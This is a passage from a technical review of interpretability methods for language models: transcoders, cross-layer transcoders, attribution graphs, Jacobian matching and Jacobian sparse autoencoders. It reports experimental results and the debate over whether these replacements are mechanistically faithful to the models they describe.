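The fixed weights can show what a latent does without reference to any prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied encoder vectors by the starting encoding of every token in the vocabulary. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Eastern European surnames. They then chose latents at random and tried to work out what each one responds to from its circuits, without looking at the text. In one case, the circuit led back to latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the latent responds to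 semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and confirmed this by checking the text.

### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. At the same L0, transcoders damaged the model's predictions no more than SAEs trained on the MLP's output, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. Even matching SAEs is a good result for transcoders, because they have to compute the MLP's output from its input, while SAEs are given that output to reconstruct. However, the researchers had chosen the learning rate to suit transcoders. In a blind rating of 50 latents of each kind, 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents seemed interpretable, a difference too small to mean much.

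Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Earlier work had found that one late MLP was important for this. They ranked the MLP's neurons, and the latents of its transcoder, by how much their activity varied over 100 such prompts, then kept only the top few and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the model did better with latents than with neurons. The most variable latents responded to years in a certain range and promoted the years that follow. But the 24th latent promoted all years about equally and made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

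Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path that bypasses the latents, and called the result a skip transcoder:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

If only 32 latents are active, a small change in the input can move an ordinary transcoder's output in at most 32 independent directions, a limit the MLP doesn't have. The skip path can take over the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, leaving the latents to describe the rest.

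The table shows results with 32 active latents. Description accuracy is how often a language model, given a written description of a latent, could tell which passages activate it.

| Model | Dictionary | Description accuracy | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 71.7% | 1.50% |
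| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 79.4% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 79.6% | 0.53% |

The ordinary transcoder was easier to interpret than the SAE but damaged predictions slightly more, and almost twice as much with 64 active latents. Dunefsky and colleagues reported more favourable results for transcoders, though they used different models and training methods. Skip transcoders were easier to interpret than SAEs and damaged predictions less. Feature absorption was about equally common in all three dictionaries, as expected, since the transcoder's loss rewards sparse latents just as the SAE's does. Unlike some methods described in a later section, transcoder training does not penalise edges.

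### Latents that write to many layers

Transformer layers often repeat the work of earlier layers. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a piece of information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. If each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature can appear as a separate latent in several consecutive layers, which fills the circuit with chains of nearly identical latents.

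Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ holds the latents that read at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off as a latent activates more strongly. A single CLT latent can replace a chain of per-layer latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced them with latents in layer 1. In graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer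 transcoders. The original model may not take the shorter path.

Swapping every MLP for the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer language model, with up to 10 million latents. The largest version had an L0 of 88 across all layers and a reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of a set of fairly hard test prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. That is still a low figure for a model meant to stand in for the original. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later latents, so the errors build up. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a CLT with 30 million latents had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7 per cent.

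### Attribution graphs

To study a single prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (the proportions in which each head draws on each token) and the numbers by which normalisation divides the stream, and hold both fixed. They also add back the CLT's error at each token and layer as a constant. The resulting model reproduces the original output exactly by construction, so the match does not show that the latents are right.

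Nothing nonlinear now remains between one latent and the next. If $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that latent $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, the edge from $s$ to a later latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers where the two latents read the stream, and $J_\ell$ is a matrix that accounts for every route from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell_t$ through the stream and the frozen attention heads. The input to each latent is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. An attribution graph shows these edges between the input tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs.

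The graph also contains an error node for each token and layer, which represents the constant that corrects the CLT's error there. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there without an explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

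Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The method replaces every edge with its absolute value and rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. For example, if an output receives 6 from latent B and −2 from latent C, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If B receives all its input from latent A, then A also has an influence of 0.75, through B. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $A$, the total influence along paths of every length is

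$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, but a pruned graph can still have tens of thousands of edges. The thresholds are arbitrary and greatly affect the size of the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, different settings left from 27 to 236 nodes.

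In Haiku's graph for "36+59=", some paths carry the approximate size of the sum, and another carries its last digit through a latent that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the ones digit changed, as one would expect if separate paths compute the two digits.

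### Virtual weights and interference

Ameisen and colleagues call the part of an edge that is the same for every prompt its virtual weight. It leaves out the source's activity and all routes through attention:

$$V_{st} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\ell}\cdot e_t$$

For an ordinary transcoder this is the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ from the earlier example.

Interference clutters these weights, as the first section described. Two random unit vectors in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, so almost every pair of latents has some virtual weight, whether or not the model uses it. Removing the small weights does not solve the problem, because a significant share of the largest positive weights in the 18-layer model (those above the 99.9999th percentile) connected latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

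The correction mentioned in the first section multiplies each virtual weight by the source's average activity, counting most heavily the tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

A weight of 10 from a latent that is never active with the target becomes zero, while a weight of 0.5 from a latent that always has strength 4 when the target is active becomes 2. However, the correction can rank pairs with tiny weights highly because they are often active together. It also hides inhibition, because a latent that always switches another off is never active alongside it.

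Limiting the analysis to a narrower subject helps more. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the weights between Haiku's latents that are active on two-digit additions, and found that most of the remaining edges made sense. For instance, latents that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from the latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

### Where the simplicity comes from

The edges in these graphs are simple because the nodes perform the nonlinear computation. The tailored bases described earlier made every layer trivial in a similar way, by putting the whole computation into the definitions of the features. A transcoder cannot go that far, because each latent only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold.

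Addition shows how restrictive this is. Suppose a latent receives $u(a)$ from the first number and $v(b)$ from the second. Its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 then add up to $u(1)+u(2)+v(3)+v(4)$, and so do its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the latent is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. This means no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so Haiku's graph needs intermediate latents like "6 + 9".

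A wide dictionary can get around the restriction by giving each special case its own latent. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint study by five organisations, that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure this way. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but the attribution graphs show only a collection of lookup latents. Goodfire, one of the five organisations, revisited GPT-2's "greater-than" task with a CLT and found latents that were active only when the starting year was close to 11. The graph for any one prompt stays small because nearly all the special cases are inactive, but a general description of how the model adds numbers or compares years would have to include them all.

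Some of the simplicity of transcoder circuits was already present in the network's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for transcoder latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these near-copies accounted for 58 per cent of latent activity in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83 per cent in the 27-billion one, but they were rare in early layers. In one layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined closely, the latents were active about a third as often as the neurons they matched. In these cases the transcoder has kept a neuron's strong activations and discarded the weak ones rather than learning a new feature.

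### Explaining attention

The graphs are also simple because they take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this often makes the graphs useless. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

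Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in this step. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying their two activations with a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. If each activation is a sum of latents with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $f_i$ and $g_j$, the score is

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j$$

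plus terms for biases and errors. Every pair of latents makes its own contribution, so 100 active latents on each token give 10,000 terms to rank. For the "Sally" prompt, the important heads seemed to be looking for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues turned down the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the word "Sally", but only where these heads compute their scores. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts.

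Explaining attention this way made the MLPs harder to explain. To work out which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues needed latents at every layer. They used SAEs on the residual stream because the alternatives they tried, including one that kept the transcoders, left larger errors. With these SAEs, edges through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

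Sparse units can also replace attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines sparse attention units with transcoders in a two-layer transformer, and recovers the circuit for repeating an earlier sequence. The model was too small to show much else. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further to make its own attention sparse. Explaining 90 per cent of an average edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. The graphs describe the retrained GPT-2, though, and the original may work differently.

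### Larger models

Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes leave unexplained. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels along paths without error nodes. A high replacement score is much harder to achieve because errors compound along a path. If a tenth of the influence at every step comes from error nodes, completeness is 0.9, but only $0.9^4$, or 66 per cent, of the influence over a four-step path is free of them.

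On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with about as many parameters, though not dramatically. Skip transcoders reconstructed the MLPs more accurately without improving the replacement score, but they helped somewhat on a larger Llama model. Lindsey and colleagues also tried the end-to-end fine-tuning that Karvonen had expected to help with circuits. It brought the dictionary closer to the model's predictions, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs explained slightly less, with the replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

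Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest open test of CLTs so far in *Cross-Layer TopK*, training them on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. Their method allows 360 active latents per token and learns how to divide them among the layers. Most of the middle layers received 12 to 14 latents each, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. When every layer was limited to exactly ten, the reconstruction error exceeded 40 per cent in some middle layers. The flexible version had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for the fixed one.

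Its overall reconstruction error was still 27 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the size of the dictionary reduces the error by about 11 per cent of its value. If that trend continued, halving the error by enlarging the dictionary alone would require one about 75 times as large. CLTs already take a lot of compute to train, because every latent needs a decoder vector for each later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million latents for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

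The resources that cross-layer transcoders require affect what other researchers can use. Google DeepMind (2025) released transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses per-layer transcoders to trace circuits in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that accepts images as well as text.

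## Do sparse replacements compute the way the model does?

A transcoder can accurately predict an MLP's output while computing it differently, just as different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it computes its output by the same steps as the original.

SAEs mostly avoid this problem. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that an SAE's latents are only a basis for describing activations. A poor basis may make the computation hard to follow, but it doesn't misrepresent how the network computes. A transcoder replaces the computation with its own, which can work differently from the network's even if the latents are easy to interpret and the error on ordinary text is low. The transcoder may then behave differently from the network on unusual inputs.

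Training limits how far a replacement's computation can diverge from the model's. An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP and has to match its output after a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to making two sorting programs agree on the contents of memory after every operation. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can diverge more, because a latent that reads the residual stream at layer 1 can write directly to the MLP output at layer 10.

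Researchers usually check an attribution graph by changing latents and observing the effects in the original model. Once the attention patterns are frozen, fixed weights determine the direct effect of latent A on latent B, so B will nearly always respond as the graph predicts. The informative test is whether the change in B then affects latent C. Anthropic's researchers made a broader comparison on their 18-layer model, disturbing the original and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The agreement got worse with every further layer.

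### A latent for one data point

Olah's toy example is a layer that computes absolute values, which two ReLU neurons per input can do exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The right latents are therefore known in advance. Each entry of $x$ in the training data was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learned almost exactly the right latents.

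Olah then made 5 per cent of the training inputs identical. The repeated point was $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an additional latent, which contributes

$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the dot product at $x = p$ is 3, so the latent activates at strength 1 and writes $p$, which is the correct output. At $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$ it stays off. The latents for the first three entries also changed so that they no longer activated on $p$. One active latent therefore replaced three, which lowered the sparsity penalty. The transcoder had memorised $p$, although the layer itself does not treat $p$ specially.

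Such latents appeared only when the data contained a repeated point and training penalised activity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two. A latent like this is not always a mistake, because language models probably do memorise some of the text they see often. But a transcoder may learn the same kind of latent whether or not the model has memorised anything.

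### Matching the Jacobian

Although the memorising latent gives the right output at $p$, it responds wrongly to small changes. If the first entry of the input rises slightly, only the first output of the true layer rises. The latent raises all three. For the first three inputs and outputs, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

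Olah therefore added a term to the transcoder's loss that penalises the difference between the two tables:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which is 6 here. Jacobian matching aims to copy the layer's Jacobian, whereas the methods in the next section aim to make a Jacobian sparse.

Comparing Jacobians works better than comparing weights directly, because reordering or rescaling a layer's neurons can change the weights without changing the layer's outputs or its Jacobian. Researchers can also use the Jacobian to check a transcoder's computation without deciding what any of its latents mean.

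Computing a full Jacobian for every token would be extremely expensive, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs has a million derivatives. The loss can instead be estimated from random vectors $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v \rVert_2^2$$

The constant $K$ depends on the length of the vectors. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, $K$ is 1. In the example, the entries of $v$ all have the same sign in a quarter of the draws, which gives a squared length of 12. The other three quarters give 4. The average is 6, the same as in the full calculation, and each draw needs only the layer's response to a change in one direction.

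Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three entries used in $p$ still differed slightly from the ideal ones. Research on distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a larger one, has likewise found that matching Jacobians helps the small network share the larger one's mechanisms, but not perfectly.

A transcoder can also satisfy the new term in an unintended way. Olah observed latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents are barely active, so they incur little sparsity penalty, but their large derivatives alter the Jacobian. A sparsity penalty that levels off for strong activations reduces this problem because it comes closer to counting active latents.

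Even without such tricks, an exact match may be undesirable. Suppose a network stores one feature across ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is active, Olah expects the layer to respond strongly in one direction and weakly in nine others. The weak responses are interference, a side effect of superposition, and a transcoder that matched the layer exactly would have to model them too.

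Olah's note separates two complaints about transcoders that people often confuse. One is that transcoders are unfaithful, meaning they use the wrong mechanism. The other is that they describe the right mechanism in an unnecessarily complicated way, for example by covering a smooth curve with hundreds of latents. Olah worries more about unfaithfulness, since complexity only makes an explanation harder to understand. The absolute-value example shows that making a description simpler can also make it less faithful, because the memorising latent made the description sparser but false. In Poincaré's choice between geometries, by contrast, the simpler description was never wrong about a measurement.

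### How well do real transcoders match?

The toy example does not show how often transcoders for language models are unfaithful, and Olah asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. Researchers have since compared Jacobians in real models and found a poor match.

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in the 18-layer model. The similarity seemed to fall as the transcoders got larger, even though larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better. Part of the reason is that the number of active latents limits how many independent directions a transcoder can respond in. With 50 active latents and an MLP that responded equally strongly in 1,000 directions, the best possible similarity would be $\sqrt{50/1000}$, or 0.22. The limit is less severe for real MLPs, which respond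 more strongly in some directions than others. Still, a low score can reflect what a transcoder leaves out as well as what it gets wrong.

Their alternative avoids the limit by making each sparse unit a small matrix instead of a single direction:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t\,x$$

The function $\phi$ determines whether unit $t$ is active, and an active unit applies the matrix $U_t V_t$ to the input. At the same L0, these mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. But they were harder to use in circuits. A matrix has no fixed output direction to label, so the researchers needed SAEs before and after the layer to supply the features. Some units performed interpretable computations, but many edges ran through units that simply responded to words such as "is". In Olah's terms, the method seems more faithful but somewhat less simple.

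Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similarity of about 0.3 for a transcoder in Gemma 3 4B. The latents that nearly copy single neurons, described in the previous section, reached the same score on their own, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. Both groups include many of the latents active on a typical token in late layers, so the limit on independent directions probably does not explain the gap. This is fairly strong evidence that many of the remaining latents do not follow the MLP's local behaviour. But the researchers tested only very small changes to the input, not whether the latents predict the effects of larger interventions.

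In a more favourable test, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model designed so that each MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors. Transcoders recovered these vectors with an average cosine similarity about 53 per cent higher than that of SAEs. This supports the idea that transcoders capture more of the computation than SAEs, at least when the computation has the sparse form that transcoders assume.

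### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

The freedom to write to many layers creates another way to be unfaithful. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated it with a network that they built by hand. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

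$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, $e$ and $g$ are 1 and the answer $i$ is also 1. If only one pair differs, the sum of the four intermediate values is 1 and $i$ is 0.

Lange and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on the 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's activations perfectly. The per-layer transcoders kept the network's two steps, with second-layer latents that read only the intermediate values $e$ to $h$ and activated only when the answer was true. The CLT used eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The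 CLT's circuit therefore runs straight from the inputs to the answer, even though removing the second-layer neuron from the real network removes the answer.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. When the answer is true, three of the network's neurons are active, and the CLT can replace all of them with one latent. Letting that latent write to another layer costs very little. In the standard penalty for CLTs, a latent with strength $a_i$ and decoder vectors $d_i^1, \dots, d_i^N$ for $N$ layers costs

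$$\tanh\left(c\,a_i\sqrt{\lVert d_i^1\rVert^2 + \dots + \lVert d_i^N\rVert^2}\right)$$

Suppose $c\,a_i$ is 1 and every decoder vector has length one. The penalty is then 0.76 for a latent that writes to one layer and 0.96 for a latent that writes to four, whereas four separate latents that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 3.05. A TopK rule counts only active latents, so additional decoders don't count toward its limit. The method of Zhuo and colleagues may even favor latents with additional decoders, since it ranks a latent partly by the combined length of its decoder vectors.

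A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing. This doesn't necessarily discourage shortcuts, because the penalty applies only to active latents, and a lookup table can have thousands of entries with only one active at a time.

### Would unusual inputs reveal the shortcut?

One reader of the study asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that faithfulness matters because it helps predict a model's behaviour in new situations. Another thought a one-layer CLT could compute the function correctly in general, and wondered whether skipping a step would then matter.

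Over a limited range, such a CLT is possible. One can replace the second layer with four latents that read the original inputs, one for each choice of signs:

$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\bigr)$$

Their sum equals $i$ for all values of the inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. Outside that range, the two can differ. For example, when $a$ and $b$ are 0, $c$ is 2 and $d$ is −1, the network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. Whether testing on unusual inputs exposes a shortcut therefore depends on which inputs are tested.

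Changing an intermediate value is a more reliable test. For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, setting $e$ to zero changes the network's output from 1 to 0. The shortcut does not use $e$, so its output stays at 1.

Lange replied to the readers that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solves a problem, and that even perfect outputs on every input would not establish this. For example, two people can both multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught at school. The first reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because those predictions can include the effects of interventions, on which the two circuits differ.

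### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs of skipped steps. If CLTs move computation into early latents, more latents should be active in early layers than in late ones. They trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using closely matched training setups and 10,000 latents per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers, so the pattern does not come from the activations alone.

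They then traced circuits for 60 prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed a similar amount to the score of the model's chosen token. With a CLT, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2 because it used existing dictionaries from different teams, and those dictionaries may differ in other ways.

A larger test gives only partial support. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, some early layers received more latents than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest. Layer 3, for example, received 13.8 on average, almost as many as the hardest layers. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the decoders that Lange and colleagues described, which the sparsity constraint barely limits. But the number of latents was highest at layer 16 of 36, and between layers 5 and 27 it closely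 tracked reconstruction difficulty. A CLT trained with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK peaked at the same layer. The extreme concentration in the first layer of GPT-2 therefore does not seem to be a general property of CLTs.

### Two accounts of a software licence

The clearest practical disagreement concerns a phrase from the MIT licence, a short text included with a lot of software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell".

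The circuit from per-layer transcoders has two main groups of late latents. One promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in the same form. Together they make "sell" nearly certain. If this circuit is accurate, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar even when reciting a memorised text, and adds a small correction for the exact wording.

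The CLT's circuit also has a latent for "sell", but nothing corresponding to the group for present-tense verbs. Its important latents connect mainly to latents in the first two layers, which identify particular words or are active on almost everything. This suggests that the model has simply memorised the licence.

Lange and colleagues favour the first account, and tested whether the verb latents were real. The latents activated at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing two of them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and also shifted predictions towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented licence. The model evidently responds to these directions in a general way, which is hard to reconcile with a circuit containing only memorised associations.

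The example does not settle how the model normally recites the licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right here, and that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced an intermediate step that the model does not use. A reader objected that the example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions likely, and that they were working on more cases.

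They also note that their analysis leaves out attention, and that a network with 16 possible inputs is unusually easy to replace with a lookup table. The same shortcut may be impractical for the far more varied inputs of a language model. Earlier perturbation tests on Anthropic's 18-layer model provide some evidence that CLTs don't skip many important steps in that model. CLTs predicted the direction of changes about as well as per-layer transcoders did, and they would probably have done worse if they skipped many such steps.

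### Can cross-layer transcoders be repaired?

Giving up cross-layer decoders would bring back the chains of duplicate latents that they were meant to remove. But a CLT represents a feature that persists through ten layers and a shortcut past ten layers of computation in much the same way. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had already listed as an open question what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

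Lange and colleagues suggest comparing the directions in which the earlier and later layers write. If the directions are very different, the earlier layer is probably computing an intermediate feature. A causal test is to stop the later layer from reading the earlier layer's output. The behaviour should break if the later layer was transforming an intermediate result, but not if the layers were only reinforcing one feature.

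Lange and colleagues thought the most promising repair was to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers would incur four times the penalty of writing to one, but they had not tried it. A reader who tried it on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. The decoder vectors also varied more in length, which made the penalty harder to tune. The experiment was small and informal, but it suggests that the way decoders are penalised may not be the whole explanation.

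Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. Latents could still skip steps within the five layers, but a feature that persists for longer would need several latents. Lange and colleagues also considered rewarding latents whose activity tracks that of real neurons, and penalising large differences in L0 between layers. That penalty could make a CLT learn unnecessary latents for a layer that does very little.

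In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski studied the connections using two publicly available CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They took this as preliminary evidence that the connections are unfaithful, because in ordinary transcoders the latents that resembled neurons had matched the MLP's Jacobian best. But a latent for a feature that several layers really do compute together would also write to many layers and resemble no single neuron. Distinguishing between these explanations would require interventions between the layers.

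## Can features and their connections be made sparse together?

Training a transcoder rewards sparse latents but not sparse connections between them. Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik and colleagues introduced in February 2025, aim for both. The method trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalises the derivatives that connect their latents. The model's own MLP stays in place between the two SAEs, so the method only chooses the bases that describe the MLP's computation and cannot replace that computation with a different one, as a transcoder can.

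### The Jacobian penalty

Let $f$ be the MLP, with input $x$ and output $y$. The function from input latents to output latents is

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

The steps run from right to left. The rule $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ strongest input latents, the input SAE's decoder $d_x$ turns them into an activation, the MLP processes it, and the output SAE's encoder $e_y$ finds the output latents. If $J$ is the Jacobian of this function, training minimises

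$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert$$

The first two terms are the SAEs' reconstruction errors. TopK keeps the activations sparse, so they need no penalty. The last term adds up the sizes of all the derivatives as a substitute for counting edges. With $\lambda = 0$, the method trains two ordinary SAEs.

The terms in this loss can conflict, as they do for the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) from an earlier section. Its entries add up to 8 in the original axes but 4 + 2 = 6 in the $u$ and $v$ axes, so the Jacobian term is smaller with $u$ and $v$. If most inputs lie along the original axes and only one latent may be active, the reconstruction terms are smaller with the original axes, because neither $u$ nor $v$ alone can reproduce such an input.

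The full Jacobian is far too large to compute during training. Two dictionaries of 32,000 latents have about a billion derivatives between them for each token, and a batch of 1,000 tokens has a trillion. TopK removes nearly all of them. Slightly changing an inactive input latent does nothing, because $\tau_k$ still discards it, and an inactive output latent stays at zero. With 32 active latents on each side, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 derivatives per token can differ from zero. For an MLP with first-layer weights $W_1$, second-layer weights $W_2$ and nonlinearity $\sigma$, they are

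$$J_{\text{active}} = \bigl(W_y^{\text{enc}}\,W_2\bigr)\;\sigma'(z)\;\bigl(W_1\,W_x^{\text{dec}}\bigr)$$

Here $W_y^{\text{enc}}$ and $W_x^{\text{dec}}$ contain only the vectors of active latents, and $\sigma'(z)$ holds the slope of each neuron's nonlinearity at its current input. Evaluating the formula takes three matrix multiplications.

On Pythia-70m, a small language model, training a pair of SAEs with the Jacobian penalty took 72 minutes, about 6 minutes more than training two ordinary SAEs separately at 33 minutes each. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) cites the method as evidence that such penalties are practical for large language models, although the largest model Farnik and colleagues tested had only 410 million parameters.

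They also had to change how they trained the two SAEs together. At first, they trained the output SAE on the MLP's outputs for the input SAE's reconstructions, so this data shifted whenever the input SAE changed. Training became more stable when both SAEs used the model's real activations.

### What the penalty costs

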